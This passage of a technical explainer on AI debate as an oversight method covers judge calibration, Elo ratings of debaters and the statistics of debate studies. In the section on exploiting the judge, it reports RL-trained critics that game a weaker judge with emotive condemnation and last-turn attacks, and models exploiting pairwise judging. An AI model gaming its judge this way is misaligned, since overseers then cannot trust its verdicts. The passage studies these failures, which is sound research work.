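A token probability measures how likely the model is to write a particular letter, which is not always how likely the answer is to be right. It can also reflect position bias, so a verdict that flips when the answers swap places may still come with 98% confidence in each order. Averaging each answer's probability over the two orders then gives 50%, correctly reflecting the verdict's unreliability.

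Written reasoning causes a different problem. A model that has just written several sentences concluding that A is correct will almost certainly write "A" next, however weak the reasoning was. The probability it assigns to "A" then mainly shows that the answer agrees with the preceding text.

The probabilities a judge model states aren't necessarily well calibrated. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* found that GPT-4-Turbo's were overconfident. After further training on human verdicts from the studies by Michael and Khan, the model was more accurate and better calibrated on held-out transcripts. Its confidence was best calibrated when measured from the token probabilities of the two debaters' names, which no longer bunched near 0% and 100%.

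The researchers needed calibrated confidence because they used it to reward debaters in training. A judge who gives nearly every winner 99% can't reward a small improvement in an argument. They also tried using the logarithm of the judge's confidence as the reward, but debaters trained on the confidence itself narrowly beat those trained on its logarithm. Raw confidence would be a poor reward for training a judge, who could get a higher reward by exaggerating. This problem doesn't arise for debaters because they aren't reporting a belief.

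More recent models can also be confidently wrong. Carro and colleagues assigned true or false general beliefs to Claude Sonnet 4 judges and asked them to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. After debate, average confidence was 82 among the judges with true beliefs, who were nearly always right, and 80 among those with false beliefs, who were nearly always wrong. The model may have reported high confidence only because it was following instructions, but a supervisor could hardly have used its ratings to tell the two groups apart.

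Changes in confidence were just as uninformative about changes in accuracy. After consultancy, the model's confidence fell by 5 points in the group whose accuracy rose by 10 points, and by 7 points in the group whose accuracy fell by 17 points.

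## Rating debaters by who beats whom

A debater's win rate depends on its opponents. A model that wins 60% of its debates against weak opponents may be less persuasive than one that wins 50% against strong ones. Ratings correct for this by giving each debater a single number, chosen so that the differences between the numbers predict who beats whom.

Ratings, like win rates, don't require researchers to know the correct answers. Khan and colleagues recommend using ratings, rather than judge accuracy, to decide whether a change has improved a debater. When they gave the dishonest debater its own prompt with tips on deception, judge accuracy went up, usually because the debater admitted it was defending the wrong answer. A debater that admits this wins less often, so its rating falls.

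Ratings also let researchers test whether judges become more accurate as debaters become more persuasive. This matters because training on a judge's verdicts rewards persuasion, whether or not it leads the judge to the truth.

### From win rates to ratings

The **Bradley–Terry model** gives each debater a positive strength *s* and assumes that the odds of one debater beating another equal the ratio of their strengths:

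P(1 beats 2) = *s*<sub>1</sub> / (*s*<sub>1</sub> + *s*<sub>2</sub>)

A debater with twice its opponent's strength wins two debates for every one it loses, or 67% of the time. The model also implies that odds multiply. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1, and B beats C at 3 to 1, then A should beat C at 6 to 1, or 86% of the time.

An **Elo rating** *E* expresses the same strength on a logarithmic scale, with *s* = 10<sup>*E*/400</sup>. Substituting this into the formula and dividing the top and bottom by *s*<sub>1</sub> gives:

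P(1 beats 2) = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*E*<sub>2</sub> − *E*<sub>1</sub>)/400</sup>)

Equal ratings predict a 50% win rate, a lead of 100 points predicts 64%, and a lead of 400 predicts 91%. By the same formula, a win rate of *p* corresponds to a rating gap of 400 log<sub>10</sub>(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

Three debaters from Khan and colleagues' tournament show how the fitting works. All three are GPT-3.5-Turbo, but each argument is chosen from two drafts for the first debater, four for the second and eight for the third.

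| Match | Observed win rate | Gap implied by this match | Fitted gap | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 drafts against 4 | 55.6% | 39 | 35 | 55.1% |
| 4 drafts against 2 | 57.9% | 55 | 52 | 57.4% |
| 8 drafts against 2 | 61.7% | 83 | 87 | 62.3% |

The first two matches imply that the eight-draft version leads the two-draft version by 94 points, but the match between them implies a lead of 83, so no set of three ratings can reproduce all three results exactly. Khan and colleagues chose the ratings that minimise the sum of the squared differences between predicted and observed win rates. If we apply this method to these three matches alone and set the two-draft version to 0, the ratings are 0, 52 and 87.

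### Tournaments and scales

Khan and colleagues had the two debaters in every match swap sides on all 291 questions, and averaged the two win rates, so that neither debater would benefit from getting the easier answers.

A round-robin tournament, in which every debater meets every other, would take 190 matches with 20 debaters. Khan and colleagues instead used a Swiss tournament, which pairs debaters with similar records and avoids rematches. Each debater played four matches, for a total of 40. Close matches are the most informative, because when one debater wins almost every time, the results don't show how much better it is.

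The pairing is imperfect because debaters with similar records aren't always similar in strength. The eight-draft version of GPT-3.5-Turbo first beat two weaker versions of itself. In the third round it met one of the strongest debaters, GPT-4-Turbo with 32 drafts, and won only 18% of the debates.

Only differences between ratings affect the predictions, so the zero point is arbitrary. Khan and colleagues set the rating of Claude 2.1 with a single draft to 0. A debater rated −60 is therefore less persuasive than that model, but the rating doesn't measure whether the debater is persuasive in absolute terms.

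The scale can vary too. Kenton and colleagues' 2024 formula uses 500 instead of the usual 400. Unless this is a misprint, a 100-point lead on their scale predicts a 61% win rate instead of 64%, and their ratings need to be multiplied by 0.8 to be comparable with Khan's.

Papers also count wins differently. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael averaged the judge's confidence in each debater over the two debates on a question, and the debater with more than 50% won the question. Suppose the judge gives debater A 72% when A is honest, and gives debater B 70% when B is honest. If we count verdicts, each debater wins once. If we average confidence, A has (72 + 30)/2, or 51%, and wins the question. If this happened on every question, A's win rate would be 50% counting verdicts and 100% averaging confidence.

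### Separate ratings for the honest and dishonest sides

Khan and colleagues also calculated two further ratings for each debater, treating it as one player when it defends the correct answer (rating *E*<sup>C</sup>) and another when it defends the incorrect one (rating *E*<sup>I</sup>). When debater 1 is honest:

P(1 beats 2) = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*E*<sub>2</sub><sup>I</sup> − *E*<sub>1</sub><sup>C</sup>)/400</sup>)

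Debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the correct side, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. The researchers took this as evidence that telling the truth is easier than lying, at least in debates about these stories.

In self-play, both ratings belong to the same model, and the honest side's win rate is the same thing as judge accuracy. The formula therefore predicts accuracy from the advantage alone:

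judge accuracy = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−(*E*<sup>C</sup> − *E*<sup>I</sup>)/400</sup>)

An advantage of 100 points predicts 64% accuracy, and 200 points predicts 76%. Accuracy should rise with the advantage by construction, because both measure how much better the model does when honest.

The formula doesn't determine whether the advantage grows as debaters become more persuasive overall. These invented ratings show three ways in which a debater could improve by an average of 100 points:

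| Debater | Honest rating | Dishonest rating | Judge accuracy in self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50 | −50 | 64% |
| Both sides improve equally | 150 | 50 | 64% |
| Honest side improves more | 200 | 0 | 76% |
| Dishonest side improves more | 100 | 100 | 50% |

Khan and colleagues calculated the ratings from one set of questions and measured self-play accuracy on another set of 400, to check that the results would generalise. With a single set, a debater that happened to find excellent quotations for a few correct answers might gain both a higher rating and higher judge accuracy, which would strengthen the correlation. Separate questions remove that problem but not the algebraic link between the advantage and accuracy.

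### Does accuracy rise with persuasiveness?

Khan and colleagues found a strong correlation between a debater's overall rating and judge accuracy when that debater argued against itself. The overall rating doesn't use the correct answers, so the correlation doesn't follow from how the rating is calculated. If the correlation held for better debaters, training models to win would also help judges find the truth.

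The 20 points on their graph are much weaker evidence than 20 unrelated debaters would be, because they come from only four models. Seven are versions of GPT-4-Turbo, seven of Claude 2.1, five of GPT-3.5-Turbo and one of Claude 1.3. The versions differ in the number of drafts and in whether the model revised its arguments after criticism, but the researchers found that the underlying model predicted persuasiveness best. If we counted only the four models, their rankings by persuasiveness and by accuracy would match perfectly by chance one time in 24.

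The models also differ in ways other than persuasiveness. For example, GPT-4-Turbo quoted the story more accurately than the others, which could help a judge regardless of its effect on win rates. Comparing versions of one model avoids much of this problem. Khan and colleagues found that letting a debater use more drafts generally raised both its rating and judge accuracy.

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues repeated the test with five debaters on their text tasks and found a weaker trend. Higher-rated debaters led to somewhat more accurate verdicts when the debaters could read an article hidden from the judge. When the judge could see everything, the debaters had similar ratings and led to similar judge accuracy. Every debater did better when arguing for the correct answer, but this advantage didn't clearly grow with overall rating. Letting Gemini Pro 1.5 choose from four drafts raised its rating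 without significantly improving judge accuracy.

The two studies chose drafts differently, which may explain part of the disagreement. Khan and colleagues usually had the judge's own model choose the most persuasive draft, while Kenton and colleagues had the debater's model choose. When Khan and colleagues used GPT-4-Base instead, judge accuracy fell and its relationship with the ratings weakened. But they reused the debaters' old ratings for that comparison, so some of the weakening could come from outdated ratings.

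Errors in the ratings also flatten the trend. If the true ratings have a standard deviation of 50 points and the errors have the same standard deviation, the measured slope will be about half the true one. Kenton and colleagues based their ratings on 512 single-turn debates, or roughly 50 for each pair of debaters if they were spread evenly. We would therefore expect a small tournament to weaken the measured slope somewhat, even if the true relationship is strong.

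### Ratings depend on the judge

A rating measures how persuasive a debater is to a particular judge. Khan and colleagues had three models judge the same tournament transcripts. In one match, a version of Claude 2.1 beat single-draft GPT-3.5-Turbo by very different margins:

| Judge | Claude 2.1's win rate | Implied rating gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 86.5% | 323 |
| Claude 2.1 | 78.7% | 227 |
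| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 70.5% | 151 |

The debaters and their arguments were identical, so the whole difference comes from the judges. A judge who flipped a coin would give every debater about the same rating. A wide spread of ratings can therefore reflect the judge's ability to tell arguments apart as well as differences in the debaters' skill.

Judges can also disagree about which debater is better. GPT-3.5-Turbo with 16 drafts won 42% of its debates against single-draft Claude 2.1 when GPT-4-Turbo judged, and 53% when GPT-3.5-Turbo judged. Khan and colleagues found no clear sign that judges generally favoured debaters built on their own model. Kenton and colleagues suspected some favouritism, because Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower than its general ability would suggest. Length can also distort the ratings, because model judges tend to prefer longer arguments.

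In Khan and colleagues' study, all three judges, not just the model that had chosen the drafts, were more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings.

Khan and colleagues also tested two lower-rated debaters with human judges. Claude 2.1 with four drafts was rated 79 and GPT-3.5-Turbo with 16 drafts was rated −60, compared with 141 for the GPT-4-Turbo debater in the main human test. Judges were less accurate with both than with GPT-4-Turbo, as the trend predicts. But the results for the two were very similar, even though their ratings were 139 points apart, a gap that predicts Claude would win 69% of their debates.

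The researchers may be right that people and models find different things persuasive, but their experiment was too small to show it. They collected 519 verdicts across two debaters and two protocols, or about 130 for each combination if spread evenly. With that many, the difference in judge accuracy between the two debaters would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, even if every verdict were independent. The debaters also never faced each other before human judges, so the experiment didn't measure which one people found more persuasive. Judge accuracy doesn't show this, because one debater could be more persuasive on both sides and leave accuracy unchanged.

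### Training debaters to win

Arnesen and colleagues trained a debater directly, rather than imitating the effects of training by choosing the best of several drafts. They first trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to imitate transcripts of earlier debates by people and GPT-4. They then had the model debate copies of itself and trained it to be more likely to produce the speeches that earned higher confidence from the judge, a fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo.

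The training method, a variant of direct preference optimisation, also uses the Bradley–Terry model. It compares two possible speeches for the same side, converts the difference in their rewards into a probability that one is better, and trains the debater to match that probability. The researchers then ran a round-robin tournament between versions saved at different points in training and reported each version's chance of beating an average debater.

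Judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points after debate training (*p* < 10<sup>−6</sup>), and judges were generally more accurate when the debaters were versions of the model that won more often. This is better evidence than a comparison of different models, because every version began as the same model. But the versions are successive stages of training, so they aren't independent debaters. The small *p*-value makes chance an unlikely explanation for this model's gain, but it isn't evidence that other models would improve.

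Arnesen and colleagues found no such improvement for consultants trained to persuade the judge. In the Khan study, accuracy even fell as consultants became more persuasive. Judges trusting consultants too much could explain part of that decline. Before fine-tuning, the GPT-4-Turbo judge in the Arnesen study sided with the consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time.

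Siding with the consultant too often limits accuracy. If the judge agrees in a share *w* of sessions, where *w* is at least 50%, and half the consultants are honest, then:

highest possible judge accuracy = 1.5 − *w*

The judge's accuracy can be at most 78% when it agrees with the consultant 72% of the time, 60% when it agrees 90% of the time, and 50% when it always agrees. Beyond a certain level, a consultant can't win more often without making the judge less accurate. Khan and colleagues added the last of these cases (a 100% win rate and 50% accuracy) to their data before fitting the line for consultancy. That data point is true by definition, so including it makes the decline look better supported by the experiment than it was.

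Debate between assigned opponents has no such limit, because a judge can't side with both. Comparing the two trends is therefore slightly unfair to consultancy. Arnesen and colleagues reduced the problem by training their judge on human verdicts, which made it better calibrated. Consultancy still didn't improve as the consultants became more persuasive, so over-trust can't be the only reason debate does better.

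### Winning by exploiting the judge

Debate training can also teach a model to win without making the judge more accurate. In *Research Update: RL on Debate Games Shows Proposal Accuracy Uplift Alongside Judge Hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve competition mathematics problems as a proposer and also to play a critic. A weaker model judged whether the solution was correct.

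The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, such as by repeatedly declaring that the solution fell short of a complete proof. In a version with two critiques, it learned to agree with the proposer at first and then attack the solution in the last speech, when the proposer could no longer reply. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. Because the critic had learned how to sway the judge, its win rate rose, and its rating would have risen too.

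The proposer's accuracy nevertheless kept improving, and with the weaker judge it finished above the accuracy reached by training without a critic. This may be because the training method compared several attempts at the same problem and rewarded the ones that did better than average. Even a judge that rejects most solutions can then provide a useful signal if it rejects wrong ones slightly more often than correct ones. Wells and colleagues treat the improvement as an early sign because they reported one training run per protocol and had spent more effort on the debate prompts than on the baseline prompts.

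The result means that a critic's win rate, the judge's accuracy and the proposer's accuracy can move in different directions. Which one matters depends on what the developer wants. A developer who will use only the proposer's solutions may tolerate a dishonest critic, but one who relies on the judge's verdicts needs the critic to be honest.

In their 2026 training study, Kenton and colleagues kept the judge reliable for longer by putting a length limit on the critic. They attributed the contrast with Wells and colleagues partly to their own harder problems and more capable models. They also tried asking the judge to choose the better of two solutions, hoping that a correct solution would help the judge spot a wrong one. The model learned to exploit this comparison even faster than it learned to exploit a judge of single solutions, because the judge's preferences depended on more than correctness.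 Elo ratings are also based on pairwise comparison, which does not by itself prevent a model from exploiting the judge.

Two other papers found similar problems. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, studied prover–estimator games, a variant of debate in which one model argues for a claim and another estimates how likely its parts are to be true. The models learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or settled on strategies that conveyed no information. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, found that selecting arguments from many drafts could overfit to the judge, and that adding debate rounds reduced this overfitting.

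Gould and colleagues also found that improving both players worked no better than improving the proposer against a fixed critic. Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from preliminary runs, in which a fixed critic worked no better than no critic. Their methods may explain the difference, since selecting among drafts can't teach a model a strategy it would almost never try. If Gould and colleagues are right, the contest between evolving debaters, which ratings measure, matters less than having any competent critic.

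### Is persuasiveness a single skill?

A rating uses one number to sum up a debater's ability against every opponent. One number can't do this if debaters form a cycle, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A.

Differences between questions can produce a cycle. Suppose a tournament has equal numbers of three kinds of question, and the better debater on each kind always wins:

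| Kind of question | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plot | A | B | C |
| Motive | B | C | A |
| Tone | C | A | B |

Debater A beats B on plot and tone, B beats C on plot and motive, and C beats A on motive and tone. Each wins 67% of the time against one opponent and 33% against the other. The best-fitting ratings are all equal, so they predict a 50% chance of winning for each debater in every match.

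Khan and colleagues' published tournament results allow a simple test of whether a single rating can describe each debater. In nine groups of three, all three debaters played each other, and none of the groups forms a cycle under any of the three judges. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, any two results in a group predict the third to within 4 percentage points. A single rating therefore describes these debaters fairly well. But most of the groups contain versions of only one or two models, which are unlikely to have very different strengths. Khan and colleagues also found that TrueSkill, another rating system, gave almost identical results, but this doesn't test the single-rating assumption because TrueSkill makes it too.

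Cycles are a bigger concern in training. In self-play, a model can keep changing its strategy while its win rate stays constant, because its opponent changes too. In 2026, Kenton and colleagues therefore tested each player against slightly earlier and later versions of its opponent. The proposer improved until about 40% of the way through training and the critic until about 25%, and neither showed clear signs of cycling. But the opponents were only 5% of training apart, so the test could have missed a slower cycle.

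Averaging over the two sides causes another problem. Suppose two debaters are each rated 200 points higher when honest than when dishonest, and the first is 100 points better than the second on both sides. The first beats the second in 85% of debates when honest and 36% when dishonest, an average of 60%. An overall rating would put the first only 74 points ahead. The more the judge favors the honest side, the more this averaging shrinks the gaps between debaters, so overall and side-specific ratings aren't quite on the same scale.

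### Error bars on ratings

Each match in Khan and colleagues' tournament consisted of 582 debates (291 questions, each debated twice with the sides swapped). If the debates were independent, the win rate in an even match would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, or 28 rating points. The top debaters differed by much less than that. GPT-4-Turbo with 16 drafts won 50.5% of its debates against the version with 32 drafts, and different judges ranked different versions first.

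Khan's team and Kenton's team both estimated error bars with a **bootstrap**, which draws many random samples from the results, with replacement, and refits the ratings each time. The two debates on a question aren't independent, because each debater wins once when the judge reliably finds the truth. It is therefore safest to draw whole questions with all their matches, or whole stories if several questions share one.

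The choice of zero point also affects the error bars. If the researcher fixes one debater at 0, that debater's error bar disappears and the uncertainty about its rating is included in all the other error bars. Two debaters may then have wide, overlapping bars even though one clearly beat the other in their own match. To compare two debaters, the researcher should calculate the difference between their ratings in every bootstrap sample and report the range of that difference.

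A bootstrap over questions estimates how much these debaters' ratings would change with other questions. It doesn't estimate whether accuracy would rise with persuasiveness in other models. To reduce that uncertainty, researchers would have to test more models rather than draw more samples.

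## How many verdicts a study needs

Even if two protocols are equally good, judges will rarely be right equally often under both, so researchers need enough verdicts to tell a real difference from chance. The simplest calculations of how many they need assume that every verdict is independent. Verdicts that share a judge or a question are not independent, so studies usually need more than the calculated number.

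### The 10-point gap, recomputed

Michael and colleagues reported that judges were right in 84% of 154 human debates and 74% of 96 human consultancies, with *p* = 0.04. If the two protocols were equally accurate, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear about 4% of the time.

The rounded percentages fit 130 correct verdicts in debate and 71 in consultancy, a gap of 10.5 points. The standard error of a gap between two accuracies *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, based on *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> verdicts, is

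√(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)/*n*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)/*n*<sub>2</sub>)

The standard error here is 5.3 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, so it runs from about 0 to 21 points. Intervals built this way contain the true gap in about 95% of studies. This one just touches zero even though *p* is below 0.05, because the test uses a slightly smaller standard error (5.2 points), calculated on the assumption that the protocols are equally accurate.

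The result is fragile, because if 129 verdicts had been correct instead of 130, accuracy would still round to 84% but *p* would be 0.06. Even with all 130, *p* is 0.06 if the analyst applies a continuity correction, a standard adjustment for verdicts being whole numbers. The data favour debate, but they are consistent with an advantage anywhere from about zero to 21 percentage points.

### Power and the smallest detectable gap

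A study's **power** is the probability that it will find a statistically significant result if there is a true gap of a given size. Researchers often treat 80% as the minimum, as *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) notes. For 80% power and a significance threshold of 5%, the number of verdicts needed under each protocol is roughly

7.85 × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)²

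The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², calculated before the two terms are rounded. The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the power. For true accuracies of 84% and 74%, the formula gives about 260 verdicts per protocol, or 520 in total.

Michael and colleagues had 250 verdicts in total. If the true gap was 10 points, they had just under a 50% chance of finding it. Their **minimum detectable effect**, the smallest true gap they had an 80% chance of finding, was about 15 points.

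The small number of consultancies limited the study's statistical power. The team developed that baseline only in June 2023, four months into data collection, so it had fewer consultancies than debates. With 96 consultancies, even an unlimited number of debates would have raised the power to only about 61%.

The table shows how many verdicts each protocol needs for 80% power. It assumes that wrong labels limit accuracy to 92.5%, as Michael and colleagues estimated for their questions.

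| True gap | Consultancy at 60% | Consultancy at 74% | Consultancy at 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 4,130 | 3,220 | 2,030 |
| 5 points | 1,470 | 1,120 | 680 |
| 10 points | 350 | 260 | Impossible |
| 15 points | 150 | 100 | Impossible |

Detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many verdicts. A gap of a given size takes fewer verdicts to detect when accuracy is high, because the results vary less, but high accuracy also limits how large the gap can be. If consultancy scores 88%, the ceiling limits debate's gain to 4.5 points, and detecting a gap of that size would take about 680 verdicts per protocol. If consultancy scores 74% and debate reaches the ceiling, detecting the gap would take about 60 verdicts per protocol.

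Planning a study therefore requires guessing the size of the gap. Carro and colleagues calculated in advance that they needed at least 200 participants to detect a "medium" interaction effect between the protocol and judges' prior beliefs across ten groups. Their 2026 study had 507. In a simple comparison of two equal groups with accuracy near 50%, a medium effect by their definition would be a gap of about 25 percentage points, far more than most debate studies find.

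The reported percentages imply 92 judges in the main debate group and 80 in consultancy. The 9-point difference in their final accuracy has a 95% interval from about −6 to +24 points. The significant result was the improvement within the debate group, and the experiment was too small to show that debate beat consultancy.

Researchers need fewer verdicts if they test each question under both protocols. Only the questions on which the two verdicts differ then affect the comparison. Suppose debate gives the right verdict and consultancy the wrong one on 15% of questions, and the reverse is true on 5%. Detecting that 10-point gap takes about 150 questions, each judged twice, instead of 260 separate verdicts per protocol. This is easy with model judges, but a human study needs a different person for each of the two verdicts on a question.

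### Why significant results exaggerate

With as many sessions as Michael and colleagues had, a measured gap needed to be at least about 10 points to be significant. Any significant result would therefore have shown a gap of at least that size, even if the true gap was much smaller.

For example, if the true gap were 10 points, the studies of this size that reached significance would report a gap of about 14 points on average. If the true gap were 5 points, only about 15% of such studies would reach significance in debate's favour, but those would also report about 14 points on average. A reader who saw only the significant studies could hardly tell whether the true gap was 5 points or 10.

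Jaksic, Perneger and Combescure (2026), in *Statistically significant results from low-power analyses*, measured this exaggeration by simulating clinical trials that compare two averages. The table shows their results for a medium-sized effect.

| Power | Average significant estimate, relative to the true effect | Significant estimates within 25% of the true effect |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.12 times | 0.6% |
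| 50% | 1.41 times | 37% |
| 80% | 1.13 times | 65% |

(The last column leaves out the rare estimates that pointed in the wrong direction.)

*Enhancing Statistical Inference in Psychological Research via Prospective and Retrospective Design Analysis* describes it as a fallacy to assume that an effect must be strong if a small study detected it. A small study usually needs some luck to reach significance, and the same luck inflates its estimate.

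The 10-point gap may still be accurate. Exaggeration comes from selecting significant results, and Michael and colleagues also published their non-significant comparison of AI debaters. Khan and colleagues later also found a 10-point gap, with different debaters and judges. But a researcher planning a follow-up should allow for a smaller gap. If the true gap is 7 points, for example, a study with 260 verdicts per protocol has only about a 50% chance of detecting it.

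### What a null result leaves possible

Michael and colleagues describe their GPT-4 sessions as showing no difference between debate (78% accuracy) and consultancy (80%). But there were only 163 sessions, so the 95% interval for debate's advantage over consultancy runs from about −15 to +11 points. Debate between AI models could have been as helpful as debate between people, or considerably worse than consultancy.

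The researchers had little chance of finding a benefit. Their minimum detectable effect was about 18 points, which would have required 98% accuracy in debate, above the 92.5% ceiling. Even at that ceiling, they would have had only about a 65% chance of a significant result.

To conclude that debate works with human debaters but not with AI ones, a study has to test the difference between the two comparisons. It isn't enough that one was significant and the other wasn't. Debate's accuracy advantage over consultancy was 10.5 points with people and −2.1 with GPT-4, a difference of 12.6 points with a 95% interval from about −4 to +29 (*p* = 0.13). Michael and colleagues also suggest that more skilled debaters make debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate. Debate was about 6 points more accurate with people than with GPT-4, and consultancy about 6 points less accurate, but neither change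 was significant.

Carro and colleagues drew a strong conclusion from a similarly uncertain result. Some of their judges read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about a different statement on the same general topic. These judges were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 57.6% for judges who answered about the statement debated. The researchers took this as a sign that debate's benefit carries over to related questions. However, the 95% interval for the difference runs from 15.0 points in favor of the judges who faced a new statement to 13.3 points against them. A 13-point loss would wipe out most or all of debate's benefit.

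Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, recommend **equivalence tests** for showing that a difference is negligible. The researcher first decides which differences would be too small to matter, such as anything between −5 and +5 points, and then runs two tests, one to rule out a true difference above +5 and one to rule out a true difference below −5. If the data rule out both, the researcher can call the protocols equivalent within 5 points. At the usual 5% threshold, this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies within the bounds.

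For the GPT-4 sessions, the 90% interval runs from about −13 to +8 points, so the two protocols would pass an equivalence test only with bounds of about ±13 points. If two protocols were both truly 80% accurate, a study would need about 1,100 verdicts for each to have an 80% chance of passing with bounds of ±5 points. Detecting a 5-point gap would take about as many.

The bounds should depend on the decision the study will inform. A developer might decide that debate is worth the cost of running a second model only if it adds at least 3 points of accuracy. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends setting the bounds in advance, which stops researchers from choosing bounds to fit their results.

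Elasky and colleagues calculated minimum detectable effects of 3.3 and 4.6 points of macro-F1 for the two model pairings that gave null results. They concluded only that debate gave no gain larger than about 3 to 5 points in those pairings.

| Pairing | Gain from debate | 95% interval | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 points | −0.9 to +3.7 | 3.3 points |
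| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points | −3.4 to +3.1 | 4.6 points |

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true gain a study is likely to detect, while the confidence interval shows which gains remain plausible given the results. For the Qwen pairing, the interval is more informative than the minimum detectable effect because it makes gains above 3.1 points look implausible. Both pairings would pass an equivalence test with bounds of ±5 points. With bounds of ±3, the gpt-oss pairing would fail and the Qwen pairing would be borderline.

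These estimates are precise because the judges assessed the same solutions to nearly a thousand programming problems under both protocols. The puzzle experiments had only 120 problems. Their published intervals imply minimum detectable effects of about 12 points for the Gemini pairing and 14 for the Opus pairing, not far below the measured gains of 14.0 and 15.7. The puzzle experiments could easily have missed a smaller gain.

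### Two judges with perfect records

Michael and colleagues report that their two best judges were right in all 36 human debates they judged. Their combined true accuracy could still be as low as about 92%, the one-sided 95% lower bound. A judge with 92% accuracy would get 36 independent verdicts right with probability 0.92<sup>36</sup>, or about 5%.

That bound would be valid if the researchers had named the two judges in advance, but they chose the pair because of its scores. Suppose there were eight judges, all 84% accurate, and each judged 18 debates. A pair named in advance would have a 0.2% chance of a perfect record, while the chance that at least two of the eight would have perfect records is about 4%. Some judges were probably better than others, but the true accuracy of the best two could easily be below 92%.

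The two judges' perfect record is more surprising if some labels are wrong. If 7.5% of the labels were wrong, a judge who always found the truth would disagree with the answer key in two or three of 36 debates on average, and would have only a 6% chance of matching it every time. The two judges may have been lucky, or good at guessing what the question writer had in mind. The share of wrong labels may also be lower than estimated.

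### Time and money

Michael and colleagues took almost a year to get from their first pilots to their final results. They collected their 413 sessions in about seven months, or roughly 60 a month. At that rate, the 520 sessions needed to detect a 10-point gap would take almost nine months, and the 2,250 needed for a 5-point gap would take more than three years.

Human experiments can be much larger. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, collected between October 2025 and May 2026. In most of these conversations, an AI model or a human persuader tried to change someone's view on a political issue. The researchers recruited as many people as their budget, schedule and participant pool allowed, aiming for about 1,000 conversations for each type of human persuader, rather than calculating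 the sample size from a target effect.

That many conversations can produce an informative null result. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human typing speed and message length, its persuasive effect differed from that of specially coached elite debaters by 0.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to +1.6). They measured attitudes on a 100-point scale before and after each conversation, which gives more information than a single right-or-wrong verdict. A debate study with the same number of verdicts would have a wider interval, about ±3 points at 80% accuracy.

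Their costs also show why AI debaters make larger studies affordable. They paid the people being persuaded about £12 an hour, or roughly £2.80 for a political conversation of the median length, 14 minutes. Elite debaters earned £30 an hour plus bonuses averaging about £8.50 per conversation, and professional canvassers earned £140 an hour. If judging an AI debate also took 14 minutes and paid £12 an hour, the 2,250 verdicts needed to detect a 5-point gap would cost about £6,300 in judges' pay.

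Extra verdicts on the same questions are less valuable than verdicts on new ones. In an example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), sampling each model's answer to every question ten times instead of once lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2% to 7.5%. Using ten times as many questions would lower it to about 4.2%.

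## Verdicts that share a judge or a question

Suppose 20 judges each give a verdict on the same 50 questions, for a total of 1,000 verdicts. These verdicts aren't independent, because one gullible judge affects 50 of them and one question with a misleading quotation can fool all 20 judges. The usual formulas treat them as independent, so they probably underestimate how much the result would change if the researchers repeated the study with other judges and questions. Verdicts that share a judge, question or story form a **cluster**.

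### The design effect

Suppose each judge gives *m* verdicts, each with variance *v*, and any two verdicts by the same judge have a correlation of *r*. The variance of one judge's total is the sum of the *m* variances plus a contribution of *rv* from each of the *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs:

*mv* + *m*(*m* − 1)*rv* = *mv*[1 + (*m* − 1)*r*]

Independent verdicts would give *mv*. The factor in square brackets, 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, is the **design effect**. Dividing the number of verdicts by it gives the number of independent verdicts that would be equally informative.

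Khan and colleagues collected 953 verdicts from 21 judges on 47 questions. They tested four protocols (debate and consultancy, each with and without questions from the human judge), so each protocol had about 238 verdicts, or 11 per judge. If *r*, the correlation between verdicts from the same judge, is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 10 × 0.1, or 2, and the 238 verdicts give about as much information as 120 independent ones. The margin of error for accuracy under one protocol is about 1.4 times what the formula for independent verdicts gives.

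The value *r* = 0.1 is an assumption. At 88% accuracy, it means the judges' true accuracies have a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. Collecting more verdicts from the same judges helps less and less, because the effective number of verdicts can't exceed the number of judges divided by *r*, which is 210 for 21 judges.

Verdicts also cluster by question. Since 21 judges and 47 questions make 987 pairs, nearly every judge answered nearly every question once, and each question received about five verdicts per protocol. If verdicts on the same question also have a correlation of 0.1, the design effect becomes 1 + 10 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.1, or 2.4, which leaves about 100 effective verdicts. By the same calculation, the 1,000 verdicts in the opening example amount to about 130 effective verdicts.

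Khan and colleagues generated a new transcript for every verdict, even when two judges had the same question under the same protocol. This probably made verdicts on the same question less correlated. If all five judges had read the same transcript, one badly chosen quotation from the honest debater could have misled them all.

### Why the gap between protocols loses less

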